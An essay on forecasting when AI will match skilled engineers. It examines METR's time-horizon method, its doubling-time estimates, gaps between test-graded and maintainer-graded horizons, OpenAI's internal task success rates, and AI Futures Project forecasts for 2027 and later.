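Most forecasts of when AI will match the best engineers start from METR's time horizon, because nobody has tracked engineering judgement over several years. The time horizon has a long record, but most of its tasks don't test that judgement.

### From human working time to a success curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it is a two-hour task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the task's length. For a task that takes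 people *t* hours, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. From those two points, *k* is about 0.77, and the curve predicts a 29% chance of success on a 16-hour task.

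The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every five-hour task.

METR times people who have never seen the task before. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that someone who already knows the program might finish up to ten times as fast. A five-hour task on METR's scale could therefore take the invoice company's own engineer as little as half an hour.

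In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus objected that a graph based on 50% success does not measure reliability at all. He accepts that recent models are much better at coding than earlier ones, but points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% would give a horizon of under a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. METR expects that horizon to follow a similar trend to the others. If so, reliable agents will still arrive, but later than the headline figure suggests.

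### Three doubling times

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. The horizon was 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Metavert lists these values for later models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

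| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest ones. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR released the current version, it had timed people on only five of these and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

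The estimated growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. METR (2026) published three doubling times in January. The last column of the table, calculated from them, shows when the time horizon would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | A working month by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | February 2028 |
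| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | January 2027 |

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, and the usual figure is now a doubling about every four months. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set, it was 165 days since 2023 instead of 131.

The recent pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can increase a small reinforcement learning budget tenfold in a year, but once that budget is large, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total spending.

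Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing a good test is similar to writing a good specification, since both require deciding in advance what should count as success.

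### When maintainers grade the work

METR also calculated time horizons in its study of maintainers, once with the benchmark's tests as the grader and once with the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon graded by tests | Horizon graded by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
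| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

For Sonnet 4.5, the rounded times give a ratio of 6.25, or about 2.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, agents would satisfy maintainers about 11 months after they passed the tests on tasks of the same length. At one every seven months, the delay would be about 18 months.

The delay stays fixed only if both horizons grow at the same rate. If the horizon graded by tests started at 50 minutes and doubled every four months, and the horizon graded by maintainers started at 8 minutes and doubled every six, the maintainers' horizon would reach eight hours 22 months after the tests' horizon and a working month 31 months after it. The delay could also shrink. Between Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet 4.5, the maintainers' horizon doubled while the tests' horizon rose by less than half. METR could not tell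 which is happening, because its confidence interval for the difference between the two doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months.

Even the 11 months may be too long. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's horizons without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. If the same is true of maintainers' decisions, getting from 8 minutes to 30 would take little extra ability, and only the step from 30 to 50 would take much time, about three months at the four-month doubling rate. However, Fithian studied METR's own tasks, which are graded automatically, and a maintainer may find faults in a 30-minute change that a 2-minute change is too small to contain.

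Part of the gap must also come from the maintainers' strictness, which would shorten a human engineer's horizon too.

### Success on real work inside AI companies

AI companies have started to publish how often their agents succeed at tasks that researchers actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, reports that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

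The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's type of curve to these figures, assuming a typical task falls in the middle of its range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, but the 80% horizon barely changed. This calculation is rough because it uses only two ranges and extends the curve far below both. However, Naam also gets an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's more detailed data, after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He estimates Google's at about nine minutes.

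The difference probably arises because some failures have little to do with a task's length. If nobody tells the agent about the sales assistants, the export leaks invoices whether the job takes ten minutes or ten hours. Better models can therefore complete more of the long tasks while still failing many of the short ones.

Naam concludes that the best-known charts are badly misleading about real work. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one for real work at OpenAI. As he acknowledges, exponential growth can close such a gap quickly. A 33-fold increase is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at the benchmark's pace but about eight years at the pace of the 80% row in the table. Seven months of data from one company isn't enough to determine which pace is right.

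Researchers also change which tasks they delegate to agents, and OpenAI warned that this may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The change could also make the improvement look smaller than it is, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work.

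In a more direct comparison reported in the same article, OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers whether they would rather have its newest internal model or a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. All but one chose the newest model. However, they were comparing it with an ordinary engineer rather than an excellent one, and they work for the company that makes it. Some researchers also said that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close review.

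### Forecasts for 2027 and after

The AI Futures Project used to base its forecast of the automated coder on time horizons. In August, Lifland and colleagues called this a serviceable method with huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's coding staff, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they track how fast the amount above 1 doubles. For example, if uplift is 1.5 and the excess doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months.

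Their forecasts changed sharply in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

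METR's report was the biggest reason the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Thezvi is somewhat more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, but without a slowdown he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

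These milestones cover different amounts of an engineer's work.

| What is forecast | Who decides what the software should do | How design and clean code count |
|---|---|---|
| A longer METR horizon | The author of the task, in advance | Only if a bad choice makes the automatic grader reject the result |
| Automated coder | Researchers at the same company | Only as far as they affect the project's speed |
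| Superhuman AI researcher | The AI, within the company's research goals | Only as far as they affect research progress |
| AI that automates all white-collar work | Clients, whom the AI has to question and understand | In full, because software engineering is white-collar work |

Only the last milestone would require an AI to find out that the invoice company's customer really needs a file for her accountant. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds of reaching that milestone before 2028. A superhuman AI researcher might soon lead to it by building better AI, but the evidence from Anthropic does not show that the missing skills are improving at the same rate. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to tasks whose results are easy to measure.

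Outsiders can't check much of the estimate either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR ruled out greater computing power as the explanation, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

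Other critics object to using such measurements for forecasts at all. Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) that performance on METR's tasks is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program has to be able to score every task, which rules out many open-ended ones. The agent also never has to work with anybody else, and few tasks include severe penalties for mistakes. Marcus adds that an engineer may oversee a project for months or years, while the longest tasks on the graph take a day or two. METR's November update partly answers the objection about scoring and Marcus's point about length. But it also found the weakness in judgement that the critics expected, so there is now more evidence for their objections than when Witkin was writing.

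### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate progress on tasks that a program can grade. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits a prediction that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours by February. Even at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months, the best horizon would pass 24 hours in September and reach about 35 by the end of the year. However, the true horizon for Opus 4.6 could be as low as five hours, and the task suite behind the prediction could not reliably distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

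If METR's estimate is right, expectations of how much AI would speed up its own development were also too low. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than his colleagues, had put the chance of an acceleration like the one METR found at about 4%.

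Forecasts of long, independent work have been further off, in the opposite direction. The original AI 2027 forecast predicted that agents would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and that by the end of 2027 they would complete tasks that take more than a year. Naam calculates that it overestimated, by more than a hundredfold, the length of real tasks that agents complete at 80% reliability. AI 2027 defined task length on METR's scale and warned that real work could differ considerably, so part of that error comes from applying the forecast to something it did not measure. An employer would have made the same mistake by reading "tasks that take months" as a description of an engineer's job.
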